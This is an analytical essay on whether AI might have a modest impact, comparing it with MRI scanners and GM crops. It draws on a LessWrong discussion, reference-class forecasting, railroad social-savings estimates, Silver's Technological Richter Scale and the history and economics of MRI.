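# Technologies That Promised a Revolution and Stayed Modest, as Analogies for Forecasting AI

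## The comparison and the ideas behind it

Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) often draw on the history of earlier inventions. People who expect AI to transform society usually cite the steam engine or electricity. A smaller group cites technologies that once looked just as promising but ended up with useful, limited roles, such as magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scanners, which picture the inside of the body with strong magnets and radio waves, and genetically modified (GM) crops, whose genes scientists have altered in the laboratory. Hospitals rely on MRI and farmers rely on GM crops, but neither technology changed daily life as much as cars or the internet did. This group argues that AI may turn out the same way. They tend to make the argument in a sentence or two, without explaining how much they are claiming or what kind of inference connects these examples to AI.

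### An exchange on LessWrong

The pairing of MRI scanners with GM crops comes from a February 2023 discussion on LessWrong, an online forum where members often write about reasoning and the dangers of advanced AI. One member had posted a question about AI's effect on the century, titled *How seriously should we take the hypothesis that LW is just wrong* ("LW" is LessWrong), asking in part how likely it is that AI will not have much of an impact on the world by 2100. Some members thought this hardly worth asking. One put the chance at precisely zero, so long as nothing stopped humans from improving AI, and compared the question to asking, after the first atomic bomb test, how likely it was that nuclear weapons would have no significant impact.

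A commenter with the username Lalartu disagreed. If the first nuclear weapons had fallen on troops or ships instead of mostly wooden cities, Lalartu argued, people would have judged them not that powerful and poor value for money. That is debatable as military history. Lalartu then asked what counts as a significant impact, and listed three technologies that in Lalartu's opinion had not had one so far: human spaceflight, superconductors (materials that carry electric current without resistance) and genetic engineering. Lalartu suggested that AI could turn out the same way.

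Another participant agreed about spaceflight but disputed the other examples, noting that chemists depend on superconducting magnets in their instruments and that most of the American corn crop is genetically modified. This participant suggested that Lalartu might have meant something narrower, such as superconducting power lines or the genetic engineering of humans. Lalartu restated the claim without narrowing it, arguing that significance has no defined threshold, only a spectrum from useless to world-changing, and that some technologies that "looked very promising decades ago" are still towards the lower end. Lalartu concluded that AI products in 2053 might be "about as important as MRI scanners and GMO crops" were in 2023.

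The restatement is more careful than the list it replaced. The corn figure is evidence against "no significant impact", but only weak evidence against "nearer the lower end". In the comment, Lalartu also asserted only a possibility, without giving a probability or explaining what would hold AI back.

The respondent replied that GM crops face a physical limit, since no edit to a plant's genes will let it fix carbon faster than thermodynamics allows. The respondent guessed that the best conceivable crop might grow twice as fast, but would probably be fragile and expensive. MRI can show a doctor a growing tumour but can't treat it, and other kinds of imaging give much the same information. AI, by contrast, can fund its own expansion. According to the respondent, language models (programs that learn from large amounts of text and produce more of it) already gave more value per dollar than any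 educated worker on the tasks they could do. Returns like that attract the money to build more AI, up to and including robots that build robots.

The first two points are rough. The respondent gave no source for the doubling, and plant breeders might want things other than faster growth. A scan also changes what the surgeon does next, so "only shows" understates its role. The third point matters most, and it is where the two sides disagree. A sceptic can accept that language models are cheap to use for the tasks they do well and still doubt that those tasks will grow to cover most of the economy.

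The comparison also has a hindsight problem, since it is easy to find reasons why a technology stayed small once everyone knows that it did. The discussion partly addressed this. A respondent challenged Lalartu to show how spaceflight, superconducting transmission or human genetic engineering could have repaid its costs, even in the first excitement after its discovery. By the respondent's figures, superconductors in power lines and trains often save only 10 to 20 percent, and investors in edited humans would have to wait for them to grow up. This test is fair for the first list but works less well for the second, because MRI scanners and GM crops did find paying customers and, if Lalartu is right about them, stayed modest anyway.

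### The AI-Fizzle scenario

A fuller version appeared two months later in *Five Worlds of AI* (April 2023), by the theoretical computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Boaz Barak. It describes five futures and is modeled on a 1995 essay by Russell Impagliazzo about five possible answers to the central open questions of their field. In two of the worlds, AI brings a revolution on the scale of the industrial one, for better or for worse. In two others, it becomes something like a new species, benevolent in one and fatal to humans in the other. In the fifth, "AI-Fizzle", AI "runs out of steam" fairly soon.

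Aaronson and Barak compared AI to nuclear power, whose seemingly limitless potential thrilled people but remains mostly unrealised decades later. They suggested two ways AI might follow the same course. The first is political. They noted that many would say nuclear power fell short more for social and political reasons than technical ones, and asked, without answering, whether AI could also fizzle "by political fiat". The second is cost. If the data and computing power AI needs rise steeply with each gain in performance and reliability, humans may remain more dependable and energy-efficient for most jobs. An AI worth dramatically more than it costs to build and run would then, like nuclear fusion, always be a couple of decades away.

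Lalartu's claim goes further than AI-Fizzle. Aaronson and Barak said explicitly that AI in the fizzle world still has a significant impact, replaces or enhances some fraction of jobs and raises productivity. It falls short of the expectations of 2023 and of the industrial and computer revolutions. A technology could fall well short of the computer and still matter far more than the MRI scanner, so someone may find AI-Fizzle quite plausible and Lalartu's version of 2053 much less so. Aaronson and Barak also allowed that humanity might move from one world to another over time, so a fizzle need not be permanent.

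Aaronson and Barak said that they were not assigning probabilities to any of the five worlds. One critic, in the LessWrong discussion *five worlds of ai by scott aaronson and boaz barak*, complained that the scheme merely sorts outcomes and gives very little insight for work on AI. The complaint has some force for AI-Fizzle, because a ban, a shortage of data and a stubborn reliability problem would all lead to that world, yet they call for different evidence and would show up at different times.

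### From analogy to base rate

Both versions are analogies that use one or a few chosen cases to suggest what AI will do. Examples are "nuclear power disappointed, so AI may disappoint" and "electricity changed everything, so AI will." The person making the analogy chooses the case, and the method has no rule against choosing one because it supports the conclusion they want.

A more disciplined alternative is to forecast a new case from the outcomes of a reference class. A reference class is a set of past cases chosen by a stated rule, such as all the road projects a transport ministry has completed. The base rate is the share of cases in the class that had a given outcome, such as going over budget.

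The psychologists Kahneman and Tversky set out the reasoning behind this in *Intuitive Prediction* (1977). They distinguished singular information, which concerns the case at hand, from distributional or base-rate information, which concerns how similar cases turned out. For a publisher forecasting sales of a new novel, the author, style and plot are singular information, and the usual sales of novels are distributional information. Kahneman and Tversky argued that people rely mainly on singular information, even when it is scanty and unreliable. Later writers call forecasting from the details of the case "the inside view" and forecasting from the record of similar cases "the outside view".

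*From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg 2006) retells a story Kahneman told about himself that shows how far apart the two can be. Kahneman was on a team writing a school curriculum in Israel. When asked how long the work would take, the members wrote down estimates between 18 and 30 months. Someone then asked the team's curriculum expert how long comparable teams had taken from the same stage. The expert recalled, with some discomfort, that about 40 percent had given up and that none of the others had finished in less than seven years. He had known this when he made his own estimate, but had not thought to use it until someone asked. The team still carried on, and finished eight years later.

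Kahneman and Tversky also gave a rule for combining the two views:

corrected estimate = class average + r × (first estimate − class average)

Here r is the correlation between past predictions and outcomes, which runs from 0 for useless predictions to 1 for perfect ones. Suppose an editor expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, books of its type average 4,000, and the editor can pick the better seller in 80 percent of pairs of manuscripts. Then r is roughly 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6, and the corrected estimate is 4,000 + 0.6 × 8,000 = 8,800 copies. The worse the forecaster's record, the closer the corrected estimate is to the class average. There is little reason to assume a high r for someone predicting the effect of a technology thirty years ahead, so the corrected estimate would depend mostly on the class average.

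As the two psychologists acknowledged, an expert might object that this procedure will hardly ever predict an exceptional outcome. They accepted this limitation because a fallible forecaster who insists on catching the few exceptions will also predict many that never happen. That trade-off suits a publisher with a long list of books. It is harder to accept when the exception could be a technology as important as electricity and missing it would have serious consequences.

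The method has worked well where records are plentiful. Flyvbjerg, a planning scholar, reported that construction costs had exceeded forecasts by an average of 44.7 percent for rail, 33.8 percent for bridges and tunnels and 20.4 percent for roads, with no improvement over 70 years. To correct for this, he proposed choosing a class of similar past projects, working out the distribution of their outcomes, and placing the new project in it. The first recorded use was in a 2004 review of a planned Edinburgh tram line. The promoters estimated a base cost of £255 million, or about £320 million with their allowance for risk. The reviewers calculated from earlier rail projects that an 80 percent chance of staying within budget required £400 million. *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's Major Roadworks Projects* (2017) describes the same approach for roads.

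It is harder to choose a reference class for an invention than for a tramline. Flyvbjerg warned that the outside view may miss outcomes that have no precedent, and that the right class is difficult to choose for "new and unfamiliar technologies". Kahneman and Tversky had gone further in 1977, writing that some problems are essentially unique, with little or no distributional information available. One of their examples was the demand for nuclear energy in the year 2000. Aaronson and Barak later used nuclear energy as a precedent for AI.

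They did suggest a way around the difficulty, which is to predict a different quantity. Development projects in different industries are hard to compare by cost in dollars but much easier to compare by percentage overrun. Something similar might work for inventions. The absolute effects of a scanner, a seed and a reactor have no common unit, but one can at least ask how much of what people publicly expected from each came about.

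### General-purpose technologies

Any rule for building the class has to account for the fact that only a few technologies spread nearly everywhere. Economists call these general-purpose technologies. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"* gives three criteria for them: many other industries use them as inputs, they have inherent room for technical improvement, and they make research more productive in the industries that adopt them. Its examples are the steam engine, the electric motor and semiconductors. MRI scanners don't meet the first criterion, because hospitals buy them but industries such as steel and banking don't.

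Probably the most direct objection to Lalartu's choice of examples is that, if AI belongs with the electric motor, the history of hospital equipment is of little use in forecasting it. This objection is harder to apply than it looks, because we can confirm that a technology is able to spread to most industries only once it has done so. Even when most offices had computers, economists disagreed about how they ranked against electricity. Robert Gordon argued in 2000 that information technology did not measure up to electricity, while Jovanovic and Rousseau later compared the two eras and judged them similar.

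### "Could" and "probably will"

People use the comparison to support two claims. The first is that AI could turn out to be modest, which is all that Lalartu and the fizzle scenario claimed. A single sound example gives this considerable support, because if informed people once wrongly expected a technology to transform society, similar expectations about AI don't settle the matter. Although the claim is only about what is possible, some people reject it, including the forum member who put the chance at zero.

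It is also compatible with thinking that a transformation is quite likely. In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, the AI researcher Carlini (2025) wrote that he would not be surprised if language models outdid human experts at most economically useful mental work within three to five years, or if after five years they had become better and cheaper only in "normal" ways. He recommended very wide error bars. Even the more modest outcome, in which costs still fall considerably, might be a bigger change than Lalartu's scanners and seeds.

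The other claim is that AI will probably turn out modest. A list of disappointments can't establish this alone, because it leaves out the successes. If three technologies turned out modest, they would be 75 percent of a class of four that had looked transformative, but 5 percent of a class of sixty. To show that a modest outcome is probable and not just possible, a forecaster has to count the successes by the same rule as the disappointments. The forecaster then has to show that AI belongs in that class and that nothing known about AI in particular should move the forecast far from the class's base rate.

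## What counts as a modest impact

A technology's impact can be modest in two senses. It can be small in absolute terms, so that society would look much the same without the technology, or small relative to what people expected, whatever its actual size. The table shows that a technology can be modest in one sense and not in the other.

| | Met or beat expectations | Fell short of expectations |
|---|---|---|
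| Large effect | The internet, against a 1998 forecast that it would matter no more than the fax machine | AI in Aaronson and Barak's fizzle world |
| Small effect | Post-it notes | Human spaceflight, in Lalartu's opinion |

Post-it notes met expectations, since nobody had hoped for more than a sticky piece of paper. The internet's place in the table depends on whose expectations we use. The economist Paul Krugman predicted that its economic impact would be no greater than the fax machine's, while others were predicting that information technology would change everything. The internet clearly exceeded his forecast but may have fallen short of theirs.

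The absolute meaning is more useful for forecasting AI's long-run effect, because people expect such different things from AI that almost any outcome would disappoint someone. In this sense, a technology is modest if it has lasting uses but its total effect is small compared with that of electricity, cars or the internet. People have tried at least four ways to measure total effect, and each can mislead.

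### Sales

The simplest measure of impact is a technology's annual sales as a share of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces. But sales measure what buyers paid, which can differ greatly from what they gained.

A technology's sales overstate its benefit to the economy when there is a good substitute. In *A Quantitative Approach to the Study of Railroads in American Economic Growth*, Robert Fogel (1962) imagined a Chicago merchant who makes nine cents' profit on each bushel of wheat. If a railroad can deliver the bushel for two cents less than a boat, the merchant's profit rises by 22 percent, which is a strong incentive to send all the wheat by rail. The railroads would then collect the whole freight bill, but the country would gain only two cents a bushel, or about $3.3 million a year.

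Sales can also understate the gain. *Social savings* (Tim Leunig, 2010), a review of ways to value inventions, uses the Model T as an example. As Ford introduced the production line, it cut the car's price from $960 in 1909 to $360 in 1916. Adjusted for inflation, that was a fall of $786 in 1916 dollars. The 577,036 cars Ford sold in 1916 brought in about $208 million at $360 each. At the inflation-adjusted 1909 price, the same cars would have cost buyers $453 million more, a difference equal to about 1 percent of American GDP.

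Profits are also a poor guide to a technology's impact. In *Growth Off the Rails*, Hornbeck and Rotemberg (2024) estimated that the capital invested in American railroads brought society an annual return of 48 percent in 1890. They estimated that the railroads kept only 7 percent of that return, so an investor would have seen a return of about 3.4 percent.

### Social saving and the American railroads

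The $453 million for the Model T is a social saving, which economic historians calculate as

social saving = (cost of the best alternative − cost of the new technology) × quantity used

Fogel introduced the method to test a common belief among historians that American growth in the nineteenth century depended on railroads. He asked what it would have cost, without trains, to ship the wheat, corn, beef and pork that went from the main markets of the Midwest to those of the East and South in 1890.

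The estimated impact of railroads depends heavily on the alternative. Hauling a ton one mile cost about 25 cents by wagon and less than one cent by rail. Fogel calculated that if wagons had been the only alternative, railroads would have saved around $4 billion, more than a third of gross national product (GNP, a measure similar to GDP). But all the main Midwestern markets were on navigable water, and shipping by boat cost even less per mile than by rail. On freight charges alone, water transport was $38 million cheaper, even though the routes were much longer. Fogel then added the costs those charges left out.

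| Item | Millions of dollars, 1890 |
|---|---|
| Saving on freight charges alone | −38 |
| Cargo lost on the water | 6 |
| Moving cargo between vessels | 16 |
| Holding extra stocks | 48 |
| Wagons to towns away from the water | 20 |
| River and canal works that taxes had paid for | 18 |
| Social saving | 70 |

The largest of these additions covers two drawbacks that historians had thought decisive, slow boats and water routes that closed for five months of the year. Fogel reasoned that merchants could have coped with both by storing more food. They would have needed a month's supply for the slower journeys and five months' for the closed season, which together make half a year's shipments, worth about $297 million. At 6 percent interest this would have cost $18 million a year, plus about $30 million for storage.

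GNP was about $12 billion, so the $70 million total was roughly 0.6 percent of it. Even if rail transport had been free, the saving would have reached only 1.3 percent. Fogel's 1964 book added shorter journeys within regions. According to a review essay by Lance Davis, his estimates for these ran from 1.0 to 2.8 percent of GNP, depending on the method and on whether he assumed that people would have built more canals and better roads. For all freight, Leunig reports a ceiling of 4.7 percent. He also notes that Albert Fishlow, another respected historian, arrived at about twice Fogel's figure. Almost 5 percent of national income is a lot for one technology, but much less than historians had claimed for the railroads.

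The main objection is that Fogel understated the impact of railroads by taking the rest of the economy as fixed. His calculation counts only the resources that people would otherwise have spent on transport, and omits effects such as a factory growing because railroads bring it new customers. Fogel knew that fixing the pattern of shipments had the opposite effect and exaggerated the saving, since without railroads farmers could have grown more food near the eastern cities.

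Hornbeck and Rotemberg tried to measure that missing effect with county records from the census of manufactures. They found that factories spent on average about 80 cents on materials, labour and capital for every dollar of revenue, and took this as a sign that high markups, scarce credit and similar problems kept production too low. When a railroad brought more customers within reach, factories expanded, and each extra dollar they spent produced more than a dollar's worth of goods. Hornbeck and Rotemberg estimated that national productivity in 1890 would have been 5.5 percent lower without railroads. They added this to a 2.7 percent loss from Fogel's work on farm goods, for a total of 8.2 percent, about three times the 2.7 percent figure alone.

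Their estimate of the productivity loss rises to 27 percent if they also allow for fewer immigrants, and so a smaller American population, without railroads. That version holds workers' well-being constant, so it measures the size of the economy more than how well people lived. The 8.2 percent estimate seems the fairer comparison with Fogel, though it also rests on assumptions, including that a factory with twice the inputs would make twice the goods.

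Social saving can also be too high, because it values everything people use now at the old price, even though they would have bought less at that price. Few of Ford's customers in 1916 would have paid an extra $786. Leunig calculated the size of the error for a product whose sales double when its price halves. When the price falls by 10 percent, the true gain to buyers is 95 percent of the social saving, but when it falls by 90 percent, the true gain is only 26 percent. So the error is largest for inventions that cut prices the most, which are often the ones people call revolutionary.

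Whether an impact looks modest also depends on the year measured. Leunig cites estimates that steam engines were worth about 0.2 percent of British GDP in 1800, and that toll roads were worth at least 1.65 percent of national income in 1815. He doubts that steam's share stayed that low later in the century.

### Gains that GDP misses

Some benefits never appear in GDP. Leunig points out that if trains save holidaymakers time they would have paid $1 billion for, society is $1 billion better off whether or not anyone pays it. Better health and free services can also benefit people in ways GDP doesn't count, so GDP may understate the impact of a medical device such as the MRI scanner. Krugman mentions the fall in infant deaths after sanitation improved, cleaner air since 1970, and how much he enjoys watching concerts on YouTube.

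These gains are real, but they are easy to overvalue because they have no market price. In *AI and the Technological Richter Scale*, the blogger thezvi cited an estimate by the AI model Claude that microwave ovens had saved people $4.5 trillion worth of time, and suggested multiplying it several times to include other benefits, without explaining the estimate or the multiplier. People can also easily count hidden gains for a new technology and forget them for older ones. Krugman doubts that hidden gains are larger now than they used to be.

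### The Technological Richter Scale

Another approach is to have informed people rank technologies by judgement. The forecaster Nate Silver does this in his book *On the Edge* with a ten-level Technological Richter Scale. Each level stands for ten times the impact of the one below and contains about a tenth as many technologies. Level 1 is a passing thought, and level 5 is a product that matters within its category, such as a leading brand of windshield wipers. The following summarizes Silver's descriptions of the upper levels, as quoted by Thezvi.

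| Level | What it means | Silver's examples |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | A candidate for technology of the year, which disrupts its field and has some effects beyond it | Post-it notes (6.0), the videocassette recorder or VCR (6.8 or 6.9) |
| 7 | One of the leading inventions of the decade, with a measurable effect on everyday life | Credit cards (low 7), social media (high 7) |
| 8 | A candidate for technology of the century, with disruptive effects throughout society | Electricity, cars, the internet |
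| 9 | An invention that changed the course of human history | Fire, the wheel, agriculture, the printing press, nuclear weapons |
| 10 | The start of a new epoch for humanity and the planet | AI taking over humans' dominant position on Earth |

Levels 6 and 7 fit the absolute meaning of "modest" fairly well, since electricity, cars and the internet are all at level 8. The scale also lets us compare technologies as different as credit cards and cars. Survey researchers now use it to ask about AI, as in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

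The rankings are subjective because nobody has measured whether, for example, social media had ten times the effect of the VCR, whereas seismologists can measure earthquakes with instruments. Silver's criteria also vary. He places nuclear weapons at level 9 partly for what they could do, and most of the others for what they have done. Informed people can disagree by a level or more, and each level is a factor of ten. Silver put the blockchain, the technology behind cryptocurrencies, in the 7s and the microwave oven at 6. Thezvi considered this absurd and polled readers, who heavily favoured the level 6 inventions. Thezvi then moved the blockchain down to a low 6 at best, and thought credit cards might deserve an 8.

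The scale also can't show how rare important technologies are, because Silver assumed their rarity when he described the levels as technologies of the year, the decade and the century.

### The internet as a test case

Silver puts the internet at level 8, but Krugman thinks its economic effect was unremarkable. In 1998 he predicted that the internet's growth would soon slow and that, by about 2005, its effect on the economy would clearly be no greater than the fax machine's. Twenty-five years later he admitted he had been wrong about the slowdown, but argued that the sceptics had won "hands down" on the economy.

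His evidence was the growth of American productivity over 25-year periods, measured both as output per unit of labour and as total factor productivity, which compares output with all inputs, including capital. He thought a truly fundamental technology should raise both for a long time. After the rise of the internet, he found only a modest increase in growth between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, which soon faded.

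This is good evidence against a boom, but it compares the economy before and after the internet, whereas a social saving compares the economy with and without the internet. If productivity growth would otherwise have fallen, the internet may have done a lot by keeping it steady. Krugman called this defence an excuse, which seems fair until someone identifies and measures what was slowing growth.

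The other measures don't settle the question. Sales figures would leave out much of the benefit, because many online services are free. Calculating a social saving would require a price for the alternative, such as sending every message by post, but nobody would have posted as many letters as people now send emails. Leunig's warning about steep price falls would apply strongly here.

Silver and Krugman may also be answering different questions. Silver asks how widely a technology disrupts society, and the internet has changed how almost everyone in rich countries communicates. Krugman asks how much a technology adds to what people produce and consume, and he points out that most consumption is still physical goods and services delivered in person. Around 1920, about one in five American households had a washing machine, and by 1970 almost all owned one or could use one. Krugman asks whether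 we can be sure this made less difference than broadband. The internet could therefore rank high for breadth but much lower for its contribution to output.

The internet is one of the yardsticks for a "modest" impact from AI. Thezvi describes the sceptics' scenario as one where AI turns out "only internet big", and still scores it at 8 or above on Silver's scale. That would make AI a candidate for technology of the century, even though it would disappoint some people's expectations.

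### How broadly to draw a technology

All of these measures depend on what we count as one technology. Lalartu's examples became much narrower between the first list and the later comment, because MRI scanners are just one application of superconductors, which provide the powerful magnets in most of them, and GM crops are just one application of genetic engineering. Genetic engineering also gave us bacteria that make human insulin, so showing that GM crops had a modest impact wouldn't show that genetic engineering did.

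Defining a technology more narrowly also changes what it is compared with. Leunig made a rough estimate that the Boeing 737 saves around $30 billion a year, or 0.2 percent of GDP, compared with earlier jets. Comparing all jet aircraft with ships and trains would presumably give a much larger figure. Similarly, without MRI, doctors could often use another kind of scan, but without any medical imaging they might need exploratory surgery. James Watt's improvements likewise accounted for only about half of the 0.2 percent estimated for British steam in 1800. Silver's examples also overlap, because microwave ovens and VCRs need electricity, which he ranks separately at level 8.

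Lalartu's suggestion about 2053 concerned "AI products". If it means that a typical product might be only as important as the MRI scanner, AI as a whole could still be enormous. Each level stands for ten times the impact of the one below, so if, for example, each product reached level 6 and their effects added up, a hundred of them would match one technology at level 8. Lalartu more likely meant all AI products together. In that case, the fair comparison is with everything that superconductors or genetic engineering have made possible, of which MRI scanners and GM crops are only a part.

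## MRI scanners: what was expected and what happened

An MRI scanner makes pictures from hydrogen, which is plentiful in the body's water and fat. The nucleus of a hydrogen atom behaves like a tiny magnet. Inside a magnetic field, slightly more of these nuclei line up with the field than against it, and a pulse of radio waves at the right frequency knocks them out of line. As they settle back, they give off a faint radio signal. The signal's frequency depends on the strength of the field, so if the field is slightly stronger at one end of the body than at the other, the frequency shows where the signal came from. Nuclei also settle at different rates in different tissues, which makes a tumour stand out from the tissue around it. The surplus of aligned nuclei is only a few in every million and grows with the field, so a weak magnet produces a weak signal, and the operator has to accept either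 a poorer picture or a longer scan.

### What people hoped for

Lauterbur's *Image Formation by Induced Local Interactions* (1973) contained the first magnetic resonance image, which showed two thin glass tubes of water. Lauterbur, a chemist, recorded the signal from four directions, each giving a one-dimensional profile of where the water was, and combined the profiles into a grid of 20 by 20 points. He then added a little manganese salt to one tube, which made its nuclei return to equilibrium faster. When he turned up the radio power, only the tube with manganese stayed visible. This suggested that the method could distinguish soft tissues that contain similar amounts of water.

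Lauterbur named one medical use, the study of malignant tumours in the living body, because other researchers had found that nuclei in tumours took longer to settle. He also expected the method to be useful for examining microscopic objects. Thirty years later, the technique had flourished beyond anything he first imagined, according to Physics Today's *Lauterbur and Mansfield Awarded Nobel Medicine Prize for Magnetic Resonance Imaging*.

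By the early 1980s, hopes for MRI had grown. In Scientific American, Pykett's *NMR Imaging in Medicine* (1982) introduced general readers to a way of seeing inside the body without X-rays. (MRI was then called NMR, for nuclear magnetic resonance.) Vannier, a pioneer of the method, reviewed it for physicians in 1984, and the preview of that review called it a "revolutionary procedure", though the revolution was in clinical diagnosis. *Magnetic Resonance Imaging* (1985), an overview in a health technology journal, reported no limit in sight to improvements in scanning and image quality.

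The most thorough account from the time is Steinberg and Cohen's *Nuclear Magnetic Resonance Imaging Technology* (1984), a study for the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress. Steinberg and Cohen traced the excitement about MRI to a belief that "enormous clinical benefits" might follow. MRI avoided the radiation of X-rays and computed tomography (CT), which builds cross-sections of the body from many X-ray measurements. It distinguished soft tissues well without injected dye, and it showed the brain stem and spinal cord, which bone had hidden from other scanners. The most ambitious hope was that MRI would reveal disease earlier than any existing method and identify it precisely enough to make biopsies unnecessary.

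Enthusiasts had proposed hundreds of uses for MRI, but Steinberg and Cohen considered most of them "potential rather than demonstrated". The hope that MRI would replace tissue samples already looked doubtful, because diseased and healthy tissue often gave overlapping readings. Researchers at Aberdeen used MRI to tell prostate cancer from harmless enlargement in 30 men. They were right in 27 cases but mistook inflammation for cancer in two others.

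Because their study was for Congress, Steinberg and Cohen also had reason to raise wider effects on society, but the widest they discussed were on the cost of health care and on hospitals' finances, including the risk that public hospitals with many poor patients would fall further behind. Newspapers raised similar concerns. In 1985, the Los Angeles Times' *Magnetic Imagers Become Important Diagnostic Tool* reported predictions that the scanners would make many uses of X-rays and some uses of ultrasound and CT obsolete. One radiologist thought MRI could save a great deal of money if doctors kept it for serious conditions, but could cost "billions and billions" if everyone with a headache insisted on a scan.

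Even investors, who had reason to hope for a large market, saw MRI as the successor to the CT scanner. The investment firm F. Eberstadt predicted in 1983 that MRI's share of worldwide imaging equipment sales would rise from 2.5 percent to 30 percent in five years. Steinberg and Cohen explained that the firm based this forecast on an estimate of how many CT scanners hospitals would have bought if MRI did not exist, and assumed that MRI would take most of those sales.

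The recorded expectations were about diagnosis, and none of these writers predicted that MRI would broadly change society or the economy. Someone else may have, but nobody prominent did, and it was not the informed opinion of the time. MRI therefore fails the first condition of the analogy with AI, which is that the technology once looked transformative.

This is a smaller problem for Lalartu's comment than for the way people might use it. Lalartu required only that a technology had once looked promising, and MRI certainly had. The comment also used the scanner as a measure of size, which works whether or not MRI fell short of expectations. But anyone arguing that predictions of an AI revolution resemble earlier failed predictions will need a different example.

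### How far MRI spread

The number of MRI scanners grew quickly, though opinions differed on whether it grew quickly enough. Steinberg and Cohen counted 14 in the United States in January 1983 and 93 in August 1984, excluding those at manufacturers' own sites. By the end of 1985 there were more than 215, according to the Los Angeles Times. Gerald Pohost, who chaired the American Medical Association's panel on the scanners, thought hospitals had bought more than they needed. Steinberg pointed out that CT had spread much faster, with 921 scanners in use five years after its introduction.

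He attributed the difference partly to hospitals becoming more careful with money. Buyers were also unsure which model to choose, the powerful magnets needed shielding, and radiologists still preferred other scanners for some conditions, such as head injuries. William Bradley, who ran a scanner in Pasadena, told the Los Angeles Times (1986) that a hospital with a $1 million CT scanner "working just fine" was reluctant to spend $2 million on MRI.

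The Eberstadt forecast is one of the few that can be checked against sales figures. *MRI manufacturers feel pinch of slumping sales* (1992), in the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging, reported worldwide sales for 1991, three years after the forecast's final year. Diagnostic Imaging also expected sales of about 1,060 systems in 1992, up 8 percent, which implies about 980 in 1991.

| | Forecast for 1988, made in 1983 | Result in 1991 |
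|---|---|---|
| Systems sold worldwide | 1,250 | About 980 |
| Average price | $2.0 million | About $1.3 million |
| Total sales | $2.5 billion | $1.3 billion |

Even with three extra years, sales reached only about half the forecast. Manufacturers sold about a fifth fewer scanners than expected, but the forecast was further off on price, which was about a third lower than expected. The forecasters had expected the average price to rise every year from $1.3 million in 1983. Instead, many buyers chose cheaper models with weaker magnets. About 64% of the systems sold in the United States in 1991 had a field below 1 tesla (the unit of magnetic field strength), compared with 1.5 tesla for the most expensive models of 1983. The low sales disappointed investors, but lower prices are good for hospitals and patients.

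Use grew steadily over the same years. Diagnostic Imaging reported that American providers carried out about 6.4 million MRI examinations in 1991, or roughly one for every 40 people, and that the number was rising by more than a million a year. The average fee was $653, compared with a usual range of $500 to $900 in 1985, so the price had probably fallen after inflation. The publication expected providers to take in more than $4.9 billion from MRI in 1992, which was less than 0.1 percent of American GDP.

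MRI has since become routine in medicine and common in research. It did far better than Lauterbur first hoped, but it fell short of the hopes of 1983 for sales and for replacing tissue samples, which doctors still take. On balance, it seems to belong with Post-it notes among the technologies that had small effects and met expectations, although its effect on medicine was much larger.

### Whether patients benefited

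When the economist Victor Fuchs and the physician Harold Sox asked physicians in 2001 to rank thirty medical innovations by importance, MRI and CT together came first. This is good evidence that MRI matters in medicine, since the physicians used its results every week. But Fuchs and Sox counted the two scanners as one innovation, and CT might have ranked nearly as high without MRI, so we can learn little from the ranking about MRI alone. The ranking also doesn't measure how large the benefit was or compare the scanners with anything outside medicine.

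John Braver, a Boston radiologist, told the Los Angeles Times in 1985 that the pictures were better and doctors felt better about their diagnoses, "but it is not clear what this means for patient outcome". A scan helps a patient only if it changes the doctor's conclusion, the new conclusion changes the treatment, and the new treatment works better. Most early research examined only the first of these steps or did not get that far.

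Steinberg and Cohen identified a further weakness in that research, which was that many of the early studies had scanned patients already known to be ill. This is a sensible way to begin, but it can make a test look better than it is. In ordinary practice, a doctor doesn't know what is wrong, or whether anything is. Different settings of the radio pulses show different diseases best, so ruling out disease in such a patient might take several scans. Steinberg and Cohen expected this thoroughness to conflict with the pressure to keep patients moving through the machine.

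Owners had a strong reason to fill every slot, because most of a scanner's cost was fixed. A hospital with a 1.5-tesla scanner would spend an estimated $955,000 a year on it at ten scans a day, or about $380 a scan. Nearly two-thirds of that would go on buying and housing the machine, whether or not anyone used it. At twenty scans a day, the cost would fall to about $220 a scan, even with a second shift of staff. One radiologist estimated that one extra patient a day could bring in over $125,000 a year.

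In trials, patients who had routine imaging for low back pain recovered no better than patients who did not. The scanner works as designed, but many people without any pain have worn or bulging discs, so finding one often doesn't explain the symptoms. The trials covered ordinary back pain, not cases with signs of cancer, infection or a damaged spinal cord, where a scan can be urgent. These results are compatible with the high ranking because a tool can be indispensable for some patients and useless for many others who receive it. Its average value per scan therefore depends on who gets scanned.

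### A rough social saving

Nobody seems to have calculated a social saving for MRI as Fogel did for the railroads, but a rough estimate is possible. The best alternative for most scans in 1991 would have been CT, with ultrasound for some organs of the abdomen and pelvis. In 1985 an MRI scan cost about 25 percent more than a CT scan. If the same ratio held in 1991, a CT scan would have cost about $520, or about $130 less than the $653 MRI scan it replaced. The social saving from MRI on fees alone would then have been about −$830 million.

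As with the railroads, the charges don't include the benefits. Some patients avoided radiation, exploratory surgery, or a myelogram, in which a doctor injects dye around the spinal cord, usually during a hospital stay. In others, MRI found a disease that CT would have missed. On these figures, MRI was worth having if such benefits averaged more than $130 a scan, which seems likely because a single avoided hospital stay would save many times that amount.

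A large total saving is much harder to establish. The saving in 1991 would have had to be about $37 billion, or $5,800 for each MRI scan, to match even the 0.6 percent of national income that Fogel found for farm goods shipped between regions. If we value a year of healthy life at $100,000, a round number chosen for illustration, every hundred scans would have had to give patients nearly six more healthy years than CT or ultrasound would have. Scans for suspected spinal tumours may have done that much good, but the results for back pain make it hard to believe that all 6.4 million scans did so on average.

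The estimate is crude. Fees are not the same as costs, the price ratio is six years older than the scan figures, and Americans have far more scans now than in 1991. The estimate also assumes CT is available, and the saving would be much larger if it weren't. Still, the estimate would have to be far off for MRI to come close to electricity or cars, so Lalartu's placement of MRI towards the lower end holds up.

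### Seeing a disease and treating it

The respondent in the 2023 discussion instead said that MRI had a limited effect because a scanner can't treat what it shows. If that were the reason, MRI would differ in an important way from AI, which can act on what it finds when people connect it to other tools.

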